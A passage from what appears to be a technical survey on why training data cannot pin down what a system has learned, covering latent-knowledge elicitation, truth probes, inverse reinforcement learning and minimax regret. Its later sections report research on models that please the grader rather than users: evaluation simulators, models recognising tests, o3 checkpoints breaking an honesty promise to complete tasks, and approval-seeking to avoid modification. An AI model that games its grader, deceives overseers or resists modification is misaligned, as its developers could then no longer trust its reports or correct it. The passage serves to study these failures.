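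The result also depends on choosing the right group. With a group that permuted only 1 and 2, the calibration error for those digits fell from 0.492 to 0.005, while the error for 3, 4 and 5 didn't change. With a group that also mixed 0 with 1 and 2, the share of correct labels fell to 83.5%, although the calibration error on the ambiguous digits was only 0.009. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf therefore recommend checking label accuracy to see whether the group is wrong.

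That check can miss a group that is too large. Suppose the task is to add two digits, and the group contains every rearrangement of pairs that preserves their sum. Averaging over this group leaves all the sums correct, but a network that had correctly read 4 and 5 now gives 10% probability to each of the ten pairs that add up to 9. Xu's networks learned to read digits correctly from a full set of sums, so this uncertainty would be unwarranted. The group should contain only relabellings that a network could apply consistently throughout the task.

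Averaging doesn't fix mistakes that merge concepts either. If a network labels every pedestrian as a red light, it outputs "only a red light" when both are present. Averaging this output with the version that swaps the two concepts gives 50% probability to "only a red light", 50% to "only a pedestrian", and none to the correct answer, that both are present.

### Asking the system

An obvious way to find out what a system has learned is to ask it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* examines whether training can produce a system that answers honestly even about things its developers can't observe. An answer is *truthful* if it is true, and *honest* if it is the one the system considers most probable. A football referee who relies on a linesman's mistaken report gives an honest answer that isn't truthful. The paper proves that for a sufficiently capable system with enough information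 to work out the truth, honest answers and truthful answers are the same. This suggests that developers could train such a system to be honest by rewarding true answers.

An evaluator can only reward answers that the evaluator believes. Suppose a system learns to say whether computer programs are correct, and an engineer grades its answers. The system could learn to say whether a program works, or whether the engineer would think it works. The paper calls a system that learns the second behavior an *evaluation simulator*, and proves two theorems about such systems.

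One theorem covers an evaluator who makes predictable mistakes during training. Suppose 2% of the training programs contain a kind of timing bug that the engineer always overlooks. A system that reports these bugs gets full marks on 98% of programs, while a simulator, which predicts the engineer's verdict, gets full marks on all of them, so every system that earns the highest possible reward is a simulator. Random mistakes don't have this effect, because if nobody can predict which programs the engineer will misjudge, the true answer is still the best guess at the engineer's verdict.

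The main theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. Both goals then have the same optimal behaviour in training but different optimal behaviour where the evaluator is wrong. The paper's lemma on ambiguous goals implies that a training process that is indifferent between fully capable systems may produce the simulator.

The paper would count this as goal misgeneralization, which it defines more strictly than Shah and colleagues do. The system must behave optimally according to the training objective in every training situation. In new situations, it must behave optimally for some other goal and do very badly on the training objective. Few real systems meet this standard, since even a well-trained CoinRun agent sometimes dies.

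The word "indifferent" also limits what the theorem shows. Training counts as indifferent between two systems if, for all the developers know, it could produce either one. The theorem therefore shows only that developers with this uncertainty can't guarantee an honest system. Training may still tend strongly towards one of the two, and the theorem wouldn't apply to developers who understood that tendency.

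Truth and the engineer's opinion are not related by a symmetry. They differ on every program with a bug that the engineer would miss, so environments that distinguish them exist, but the engineer would give the wrong grade in those environments. Developers can partly get around this by planting bugs and asking the engineer to find them. The developers then know the right answer even when the engineer doesn't, although planted bugs may differ from the ones nobody has found.

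For symmetric ambiguities, the paper's more important assumption is that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables and that every question refers clearly to one of them. A surgical robot that has left and right reversed violates this assumption. If asked which kidney it is about to remove, the robot will honestly say "the left one" and then remove the right one. Even perfect honesty would not reveal the mistake, because the robot's answer and action use the same reversed concept.

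Behaviour can reveal more about a system's knowledge than about its goal. The paper builds on a theorem by Richens and Everitt that an agent which adapts well to every change in its environment must have learned how the environment works. The theorem takes the agent's goal as given. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) later set bounds on what an agent will do in new situations when its goal is only a proxy for the intended one. Their bounds hold only if the two goals stay statistically correlated in those situations. An agent that has swapped the values of A and B can fail this condition as soon as it finds the two items separately.

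### Searching for truth by consistency

The impossibility theorem concerns training based on a system's behaviour, which leaves open whether evidence from inside the system could do better. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find out what language models treat as true without using labels or the models' own answers. For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", they gave the model one text that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No". They recorded the model's activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes a text. They then subtracted the average activations for all the "Yes" texts from those for each "Yes" text, and did the same for the "No" texts, so that the last word alone would not separate the two groups.

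A small program called a *probe* converts these activations into a score between 0 and 1, which should be the probability that the text is true. The standard version is linear, meaning that it takes a weighted sum of the activations, adds a constant and squeezes the result into that range. If p⁺ is the score for the "Yes" text and p⁻ the score for the "No" text, training minimises the average over all questions of

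(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is small when the two scores add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second is small when one of the scores is close to 0, which prevents the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything.

Scores of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and so do scores of 0.2 and 0.9. Swapping the two scores never changes the loss, and each question's scores can be swapped separately. Three questions therefore have 2³ = 8 answer patterns with zero loss, from "Yes, Yes, Yes" to "No, No, No". All eight belong to one orbit, so the loss can't be used to tell which one is correct.

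The method still answered 71.2% of questions correctly across five models and ten data sets. The models' own answers, adjusted for bias towards one option, were correct 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained on labels reached 83.7%. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions before the real one, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. They note that the models behaved similarly when the added answers were correct, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop.

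Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that for any assignment of "yes" or "no" to the questions, some probe produces those answers with zero loss. They also prove, for a slightly corrected loss, that given any probe and any other pattern of answers, some probe produces that pattern with the same loss, so a probe's success can't come from the loss alone.

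One objection is that these probes may be impossible to build. The theorems allow a probe to treat every question separately, while a linear probe must use the same weights for all of them. Subtracting the averages also gives the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts the same average score before squeezing, so the probe can't put all the "Yes" texts near 1 and all the "No" texts near 0, or the reverse. This excludes two of the eight patterns. With three questions and thousands of activations, a linear probe can normally produce the other six, but with many more questions than activations it can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible patterns.

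A larger data set cannot rule out a probe with reversed answers. Changing the sign of every weight and of the constant turns each score p into 1 − p, so a perfect probe becomes another perfect probe with the opposite answers. In their tests, Burns and colleagues tried both versions and kept the more accurate one, which requires labels. They suggest that statements joined by "and" could identify the correct version without labels. If a probe sorts statements into a true group and a false group, joining one statement from each makes a false statement, so the group where the probe puts this new statement is the false one.

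This would settle which group is true only if the probe had found truth. Farquhar and colleagues accept that their theorems don't show which probes training finds, so they ran experiments. They took film reviews, asked whether each was positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of the text. With Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, the probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, 50%. Many of the consistency probes instead predicted perfectly which word came last. When the text included the opinion of a character named Alice, the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

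In another experiment, the text described Alice as someone who always gives a wrong answer when the topic is a company. Nearly half of the consistency probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, then gave Alice's answer on that topic, and the others gave the right one. Two simpler methods still gave the right answers, and a model trained to follow instructions was less affected by distracting text throughout the experiments.

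These results largely counter the reply about linear probes. The restriction to linear probes excludes most arbitrary patterns, but not a random word or a character's opinion, which are much more serious alternatives to truth. The consistency requirement may also contribute little. Burns and colleagues found that a method without it reached 70.1% accuracy using only the direction in which the differences between paired activations vary most.

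*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) gives a similar explanation. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the paired texts, which is their last word, but the next most prominent feature may not be knowledge.

Burns argues that a model probably contains only a few features that behave like truth, so people could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short, because representing what many different groups believe helps a model predict internet text. Even if the list had only two features, people could not use consistency to choose between them, because a consistent person's beliefs satisfy the same rules as the truth.

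A probe trained on labelled examples worked well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, but labels record what people think is true. If people label only questions they can answer, a probe that detects the truth and one that detects what people believe will fit the labels equally well, which is the same ambiguity that produces an evaluation simulator.

### What interpretability adds

Interpretability research, which studies how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour, can distinguish mappings that no comparison of switches can. Suppose a researcher finds a unit that is active when a switch is up and inactive when it is down. This unit is compatible with both φ* and φ′. To find out which mapping the network uses, the researcher has to trace the unit's connections to the output that means 1 and know that "up" should mean 1. The inspection shows what the network does with an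 "up" switch, and the researcher's knowledge acts as a pin. Inspection still helps, because the training labels never showed how the network read a single switch, and the researcher can find this out before anyone connects the network to a power supply.

We can learn little from a unit's activity without looking at its connections. Some networks use units whose output changes sign when their input does. If we reverse the signs of such a unit's constant term and of all the weights into and out of it, the network still computes the same function. A unit that was positive for "up" is now negative for "up", and no test of the network's answers can detect the change. A researcher who assumed that positive activity always means "up" would misread one of the two versions.

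Goals have the same problem. Suppose a researcher looks inside an agent and finds the number 3 stored for item A and −1 for item B. The agent will take A if another part of it selects the item with the higher number, but B if that part selects the lower one. Once we know how the agent uses the numbers, we can predict its choice whether we call them rewards or costs, as with Armstrong and Mindermann's double negation. The researcher can test how the agent uses them by raising the number for A and seeing whether the agent becomes more likely to take A.

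Evidence about one part of an agent can mislead if another part controls the behaviour. In CoinRun, the critic's estimates suggested that the goal was to be at the wall, but the actor kept moving right when it could.

It can also be hard to say what a feature represents, even when a probe finds it reliably. The text Farquhar and colleagues used contained the word "positive" or "negative" twice, once as Alice's view and once as the proposed answer. They point out that their probe may have detected only whether the two words matched, rather than Alice's opinion. Both explanations fit the results, but a text that gives Alice's opinion without using either word could help distinguish them.

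Someone can check what a feature responds to by looking at a switch or a pedestrian, but not when the object is a bug that every engineer misses. Researchers have to identify the feature for bugs on easier programs, where "this program has a bug" and "an engineer would find a bug" are either both true or both false.

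## Which data break the symmetry, and at what cost

If every engineer would find a particular bug, a system that detects bugs and one that predicts what engineers would find will both report it, so the report doesn't help us tell which system we have. Each observation multiplies the odds between two interpretations by the ratio of the probabilities they give it, so it helps us choose between them only if those probabilities differ.

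For the two switch mappings, φ* and φ′, this ratio is 1 for every comparison. If an annotator instead looks at a single switch and gives its correct value 99% of the time, one label changes even odds to 99 to 1, and a second, independent label that agrees changes them to 9,801 to 1.

Engineers often enlarge a data set by adding transformed copies of its examples. If the transformation is the symmetry, the copies don't help. For example, turning both switches over in a photograph leaves the label "same" or "differ" unchanged, and both mappings already predict that label. Copying can even cancel evidence. If one record lists item A alone as earning 3, a copy with the names exchanged lists B alone as earning 3, and the two records together no longer distinguish A from B.

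### Asking for labels

When rules allow several concept mappings, a designer can ask a person for the correct concept of one output at a time. Takemura and colleagues prove bounds on how many questions this takes for one-to-one mappings. With r concepts, each answer is one of r values, so q answers can separate at most r^q mappings. To separate k shortcuts and one correct mapping, the designer therefore needs r^q ≥ k + 1. Asking about every output on which the valid mappings disagree is always enough, and the designer can skip the last of these outputs because a one-to-one mapping leaves only one concept for it.

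The example with four digits and two sums has eight valid mappings. One answer can tell apart at most four of them, so the designer needs at least two questions. Asking about n₀ and n₁ is enough.

Fixing φ(n₁) = 1 reduces the eight mappings to two, (0, 1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2, 0), as a worked example in the appendix of Takemura and colleagues' paper confirms. In their introduction, they state that four remain. That would be correct if two outputs could share a digit, but the rules would then allow 16 mappings before φ(n₁) is fixed, not eight.

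A simple strategy is to ask about the output to which the remaining mappings assign the largest number of different values. Each answer excludes at least one mapping, so the number of questions never exceeds either the number of shortcuts or the number of outputs in dispute. The strategy assumes the designer has a complete list of valid mappings, which is unrealistic when there are billions.

### The exact cost of a symmetry

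If the valid mappings are one-to-one and form a single orbit, we can replace these bounds with an exact number. Let G be the group of relabellings that produces the orbit. Every valid mapping then has the form σφ* for some σ in G, and gives output n the value σ(φ*(n)). If the designer pins n to its intended value v = φ*(n), the mapping σφ* remains valid exactly when σ(v) = v. After several pins, the remaining mappings correspond to the relabellings that fix every pinned value. To leave only φ*, the designer must therefore pin enough values that only the identity fixes them all. Group theorists call such a set of values a *base*, so the minimum number of pins needed to break the symmetry is the size of the smallest base.

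| Group | Valid mappings | Pins needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rotations of the three-hour clock | 3 | 1 |
| The eight relabellings of the four digits | 8 | 2 |
| All permutations of n values | n! | n − 1 |

A rotation that fixes one hour fixes every hour, so labelling one hour is enough. For the four digits, any relabelling that fixes 0 also fixes its partner 3, so labelling 3 as well as 0 is redundant. If every permutation is possible, labelling n − 2 values still allows the last two to be swapped.

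The designer gains nothing by waiting for one answer before choosing the next question, because a given set of questions leaves the same number of candidate mappings whichever one is intended. The general lower bound can also be smaller than the number of questions needed. For all permutations of ten digits, the bound is seven, because 10⁷ is the first power of ten above 10! = 3,628,800, but the designer needs nine questions. The bound allows ten possible answers to every question, although no answer can repeat an earlier one.

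The same reasoning applies when concepts have different types. In the CLE4EVR task, a consistent relabelling can permute two colours, three shapes and two materials, so the designer must fix the labels of one colour, two shapes and one material. Two fully labelled objects with different shapes are enough, provided that one network processes every object in the same way.

When the solutions don't form a single orbit, the designer may need more pins than the size of the smallest base. For example, with the extra rule "n₀ is not 2", the clock has no symmetry except the identity, so its smallest base is empty. But two solutions remain, and the designer needs one pin to choose between them.

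### Repairing a set of rules

Takemura and colleagues also automate the process with a greedy repair algorithm. It finds a shortcut, picks an output where the shortcut differs from the intended mapping, pins that output and repeats until no shortcut remains. They compared it with a random strategy on the eight benchmark tasks, allowing up to 100 rounds. In these tests, different outputs could share a concept.

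| Task | Outputs | Pins, greedy | Pins, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| BDD-OIA | 21 | 21 | Failed |
| SDD-OIA | 21 | Failed | Failed |
| CLE4EVR | 8 | Failed | 7.1 on average, in 80% of runs |
| Kandinsky | 8 | 8 | 8 |

On the digit tasks, one or two labels removed up to 35 shortcuts. On BDD-OIA and Kandinsky, the algorithm required a label for every output, so the rules from the few artificial examples did not reduce the number of labels needed.

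The failures are puzzling because each round of the greedy algorithm must pin a new output, since a pinned output can't differ from the intended mapping again. The algorithm should therefore finish after at most 21 pins on SDD-OIA and eight on CLE4EVR. Takemura and colleagues attribute the failure on SDD-OIA to weak rules and to the difficulty of finding a smallest repair, but neither would stop the algorithm from pinning every output. The program they ran may have differed from the one they describe.

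Finding a smallest repair is provably NP-hard when the designer must choose from a list of packages, each of which can pin several outputs at once. This means that no known method is fast in all cases. An annotator who labels a whole photograph, for instance, supplies labels for everything in it. The proof considers a task with no rules, where every output needs a pin. The designer must then cover all the outputs with as few packages as possible, which is the set cover problem. A designer who can accept some unnecessary labels doesn't face this difficulty.

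### Combining kinds of feedback

For reward functions, a label could be a direct report such as "A is worth 3", but people often can't give reliable numbers. A second kind of feedback may help instead. Skalse and colleagues prove that if each of two sources can separate some pair of reward functions that the other can't, using both leaves strictly less ambiguity than using either one. This is because a pair remains indistinguishable only if neither source separates it.

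In the earlier example, the agent chooses between a safe reward of 1 and a gamble that gives 3 or 0 with equal probability. Suppose it can also decline, for a reward of 0, and that each choice ends the episode. Even error-free comparisons of single outcomes don't reveal how large the safe reward and the top prize are. But if the comparisons include the outcome in which nothing happens, which is worth 0, a person is indifferent between it, declining and the bottom prize, so declining and the bottom prize must also be worth exactly 0.

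A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 would decline about 12% of the time, take the safe reward 33% and gamble 55%. If the learner knows β, these frequencies show that the safe reward is worth 1 more than declining and the gamble 1.5 more. They don't show what declining is worth, or how the gamble's value divides between its two prizes. With both sources, the learner can work out all four values. Declining and the bottom prize are worth 0, so the safe reward is worth 1 and the top prize must be worth 3.

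Complementary sources can still share a symmetry, and combining them will not remove it. For example, suppose one source gives the total value of items A and B, and another gives the unsigned difference between their values. These sources are complementary by this definition, since each excludes candidates that the other allows. But a total of 2 and a difference of 4 fit both (3, −1) and (−1, 3). A single reliable report that A is better than B would exclude the second.

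Skalse and colleagues observe that most common sources leave similar kinds of ambiguity within one environment. They suggest collecting data from several environments instead.

### Demonstrations from several environments

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out how much a second environment can add. They assume that rewards depend only on the state and the action, and that the demonstrator receives a bonus for random behaviour, with a known weight λ. Let π(a|s) be the probability of action a in state s, and T(s′|s, a) the probability of then reaching s′. The reward functions that fit the demonstrator's policy are exactly those of the form

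R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′),

where the sum runs over all next states s′ and v(s) can be any number for each state. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent probabilities, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1, so n numbers remain free.

If a second demonstrator has the same rewards but a different discount factor or different transition probabilities, the formula applies again with a new free number for each state. Both versions of the formula must give the same rewards, so there are nk equations in 2n unknowns. Cao and colleagues prove that if the two environments differ in the right way, only one reward function fits, apart from a constant added to every reward. In tasks that never end, this constant changes the return of every policy by the same amount.

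Their condition is hard to check directly, but Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turn it into a calculation in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For each action a, let T¹ₐ and T²ₐ be the tables of transition probabilities in the two environments, and place I − γ₁T¹ₐ next to I − γ₂T²ₐ, where I is the identity matrix. Stacking these blocks for all the actions gives a matrix with 2n columns. The reward function is determined up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank 2n − 1, which leaves that constant as the only degree of freedom.

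A change of discount factor can be enough. Take the two states A and B from the example of potential shaping, in which an agent can stay or move. With γ = 0.9 and a difference D = Φ(B) − Φ(A), shaping raises the reward for moving from A, compared with staying there, by 0.9D. It lowers the reward for staying at B, compared with staying at A, by 0.1D. A second demonstrator with γ = 0.99 will fail to expose this change only if it is also a case of shaping for that discount factor, with some other difference D′. This requires

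0.9D = 0.99D′ and 0.1D = 0.01D′.

The first equation makes D′ slightly smaller than D, and the second makes D′ ten times as large as D, so both differences must be zero. The two demonstrators together rule out every change except a constant.

Rolland and colleagues tested the condition on a grid of 100 squares where an agent's moves sometimes went in a random direction. This happened to one demonstrator 40% of the time and to another 20%. The rank was high enough, and they recovered the rewards up to a constant. They also recovered the rewards when only the discount factor differed between demonstrators.

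If rewards can depend on the next state, more environments may be needed. In the earlier example with outcomes x and y, a second environment where y is 90% likely distinguishes rewards of (1, 1) from (11, −9). Two environments are enough for two outcomes, but an action with ten possible outcomes would need ten environments with sufficiently different probabilities.

These calculations assume perfect data, and small errors matter more when the environments are similar. Suppose each measurement of the average reward over x and y could be off by up to 0.1. If y is 50% likely in one environment and 90% likely in the other, the estimated difference between the two rewards could be off by up to 0.5. If y is instead 51% likely in the second environment, the error could reach 20. Cao and colleagues warn about this problem in general terms, and Rolland and colleagues provide a stricter version of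 their test for use when the transition probabilities are estimated.

Some ambiguity remains no matter how many demonstrators there are. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward function is never fully determined if the state includes a variable that evolves independently of everything else, such as the weather. For example, suppose one candidate reward function adds 5 to the reward on every windy day. The agent can't influence the wind, so the extra reward never affects its behaviour.

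This ambiguity is often harmless for the same reason. In a grid of 400 states with wind that pushed the agent, the researchers could not recover the true rewards. But after observing demonstrators under four different wind distributions, they could train an optimal policy for new distributions. They prove that, in general, every reward function that fits the earlier demonstrators leads to optimal behaviour in a new environment exactly when watching a demonstrator there would not narrow the candidates further. The danger returns if a later system can control the variable. For example, an agent with the extra reward for windy days would have a reason to switch on a large fan if it had access to one.

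All these results assume that the demonstrators pursue the reward competently, because data from more environments can't rule out the possibility that the reward is −R and the demonstrators skilfully minimise it.

### Choosing which environments to use

Demonstrations are expensive, so it helps to choose informative environments. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that designs the environments itself and sees an optimal agent's complete policy in each. They assume that rewards depend only on the state. No experiment can reveal the scale of the rewards or a constant added to all of them. For example, rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) lead to the same optimal behaviour in every environment. Experiments also cannot rule out that all rewards are equal and the agent acts arbitrarily. Apart from these ambiguities,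 a learner that can choose any transition probabilities can find the reward function to any desired accuracy with a logarithmic number of experiments.

A simple design shows why so few experiments are enough. Rewards are scaled so that the worst state has reward 0 and the best has reward 1. In state s, the agent can stay forever or take a gamble that leads permanently to the best state with probability p and to the worst state otherwise. An optimal agent stays if the reward of s is above p and gambles if it is below. If the experimenter starts with p = 0.5 and halves the remaining range after each choice, ten experiments locate the reward to within about 0.001. Each experiment can give every state its own gamble, so adding states only lengthens the initial search for the best and worst ones.

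Few real experimenters have this much control. Amin and Singh show that a learner limited to a fixed list of environments can come within logarithmic factors of the best strategy by repeatedly choosing the most informative environment.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to demonstrators who don't always take the best action. The method suits a robotics laboratory that can easily change the weight or friction of an object but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. The learner first cycles through all the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly chooses the environment that should add the most information about the most uncertain parts of the reward.

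The method measures information by how strongly the demonstrator's policy would respond to a small change in the reward. For potential shaping, the response is zero. After n rounds, the learned reward's worst shortfall across the available environments is roughly proportional to 1/n, and this rate doesn't depend on how many environments are available. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward.

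The guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner knows how random the demonstrator is. A mistake about the demonstrator adds an error proportional to how far the demonstrator is from optimal. The method can also leave an error in environments outside the list, and more data will not remove it. If every environment on the list made the agent take both A and B or neither, the learner could choose perfectly among them and still not know whether A or B is better.

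### Searching for levels with high regret

A designer with a correct reward function may not know which situations would expose a rival goal. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek and colleagues let an adversary look for them. They call a level C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the rival goal falls more than C short of the best possible return for the intended goal. The *regret* of a policy π in a level θ is its own shortfall there:

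regret(π, θ) = (best possible return in θ) − (return of π in θ).

In minimax regret training, an adversary chooses levels that maximize the policy's regret, while the policy is trained to minimize it. A policy that pursues a rival goal has high regret on levels that distinguish that goal from the intended one, so the adversary can find these levels without knowing the rival goal.

In a cheese maze, an adversary that selected levels for low return could choose ones where walls block the mouse's way to the cheese. Every policy gets a return of 0 on these levels, so the mouse learns nothing from training on them. The best possible return is also 0, so their regret is 0 and the regret-seeking adversary does not select them.

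The guarantee has a short proof. A policy that can see each level's layout could in principle act optimally in every level, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is 0. If training comes within ε of that minimum, the trained policy's regret is at most ε on every distribution of levels the adversary could have chosen. This includes the deployment distribution, provided that its levels come from the same space.

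Suppose that returns are scaled from 0 to 1, that training tolerates a shortfall of 0.01, and that 1% of training levels are distinguishing. Suppose also that every deployment level is distinguishing, with C = 0.9. Ordinary training could then accept a policy that loses more than 0.9 in deployment, while minimax regret training with the same tolerance guarantees a loss of at most 0.01. If the adversary finds levels that are only close to the worst, this guarantee weakens in proportion to the gap.

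In practice, an adversary must search for levels and estimate regret. The strongest version that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested kept a collection of high-regret levels, edited them to create similar ones, and calculated the best possible return exactly. It was highly robust to goal misgeneralization in all three of their maze games, even when only one in 100,000 of the underlying levels was distinguishing. Ordinary training needed between 1% and 10% of the levels to be distinguishing.

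The exact calculation is possible only because the mazes are simple. A more practical version estimated the best possible return in a level as the highest return any earlier policy had achieved there. In the game with keys and chests, the adversary that used this estimate and edited levels did worse than ordinary training. Most training levels had three keys and ten chests, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The distinguishing levels had ten keys and three chests, and the agents rarely got a high return there by chance, so the estimated regret stayed low and the adversary chose other levels. The estimate is therefore least reliable in levels where the agent has never behaved as intended.

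The method also requires the reward to be correct in the distinguishing levels, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues state as an assumption. CoinRun satisfies this assumption. But if people provide the rewards, they may judge unusual levels badly, and an adversary that concentrates training on those levels will then reinforce their mistakes.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Some language models may learn to seek high scores from the *grader*, the automated process that rates their answers in training, instead of doing what users or developers want. Like an evaluation simulator, such a model can get high reward on every training task, so adding tasks where these goals conflict doesn't correct it.

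In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore change what the model believes about the grader and observe whether its behaviour changes. They fine-tune models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that describe a world in which the grader has certain preferences. The documents never describe how AI models respond to those preferences, so the model can't simply imitate the response. The researchers don't put the preferences in the prompt because capable models sometimes recognise such a prompt as a test and choose the answer they expect the testers to approve.

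Changing only the model's belief about the grader was not enough to break the symmetry. A model that learns that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of writing Python code, may conclude that users like them too. It would then write more of them whether it wanted to help users or please the grader. The researchers saw this kind of inference in early experiments.

They trained two copies of each model on opposite worlds. In one, the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer ordinary loops. In the other, the preferences are swapped. If the share of answers with comprehensions is p in the first world and q in the second, p − q measures how closely the model follows the grader's preference. A model that follows users' preferences has a negative score. A model that favors comprehensions regardless of who prefers them uses them equally in both worlds and scores 0.

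To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the test identified the right target for all three. They then applied it to checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 with no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader grew on average as training continued, while results for conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed little.

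Another test used a more serious conflict. The model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could complete a coding task only by breaking the promise. In one world, the grader rewarded completing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership preferred completing the task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
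|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Before reading any of the documents, the later version broke the promise about as often as it did after reading those that described a grader that rewarded completion, so it may already have assumed that completion was what counted. The earlier version broke its promise less often after reading either set of documents, perhaps because both sets drew attention to honesty. This side effect is a reason to compare the two worlds with each other rather than with the original model.

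Training a model to cheat on tests for reward had a similar effect. In gpt-oss-120b, the average shift in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

The method requires substantial training, since every pair of conflicting preferences needs two fine-tuned copies and about 20 million tokens of text for each. The results apply only to the kinds of task tested, and the model may not always recall the new beliefs while doing a task. Højmark and colleagues also can't rule out that some unnoticed feature of the documents made one side more persuasive.

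The test also can't show why a model follows the grader. One model might value approval for its own sake, while another seeks it only to avoid modification and keep some other goal. Both follow the grader whenever they believe one is present, so telling them apart would require evidence from situations where they believe nobody is checking.
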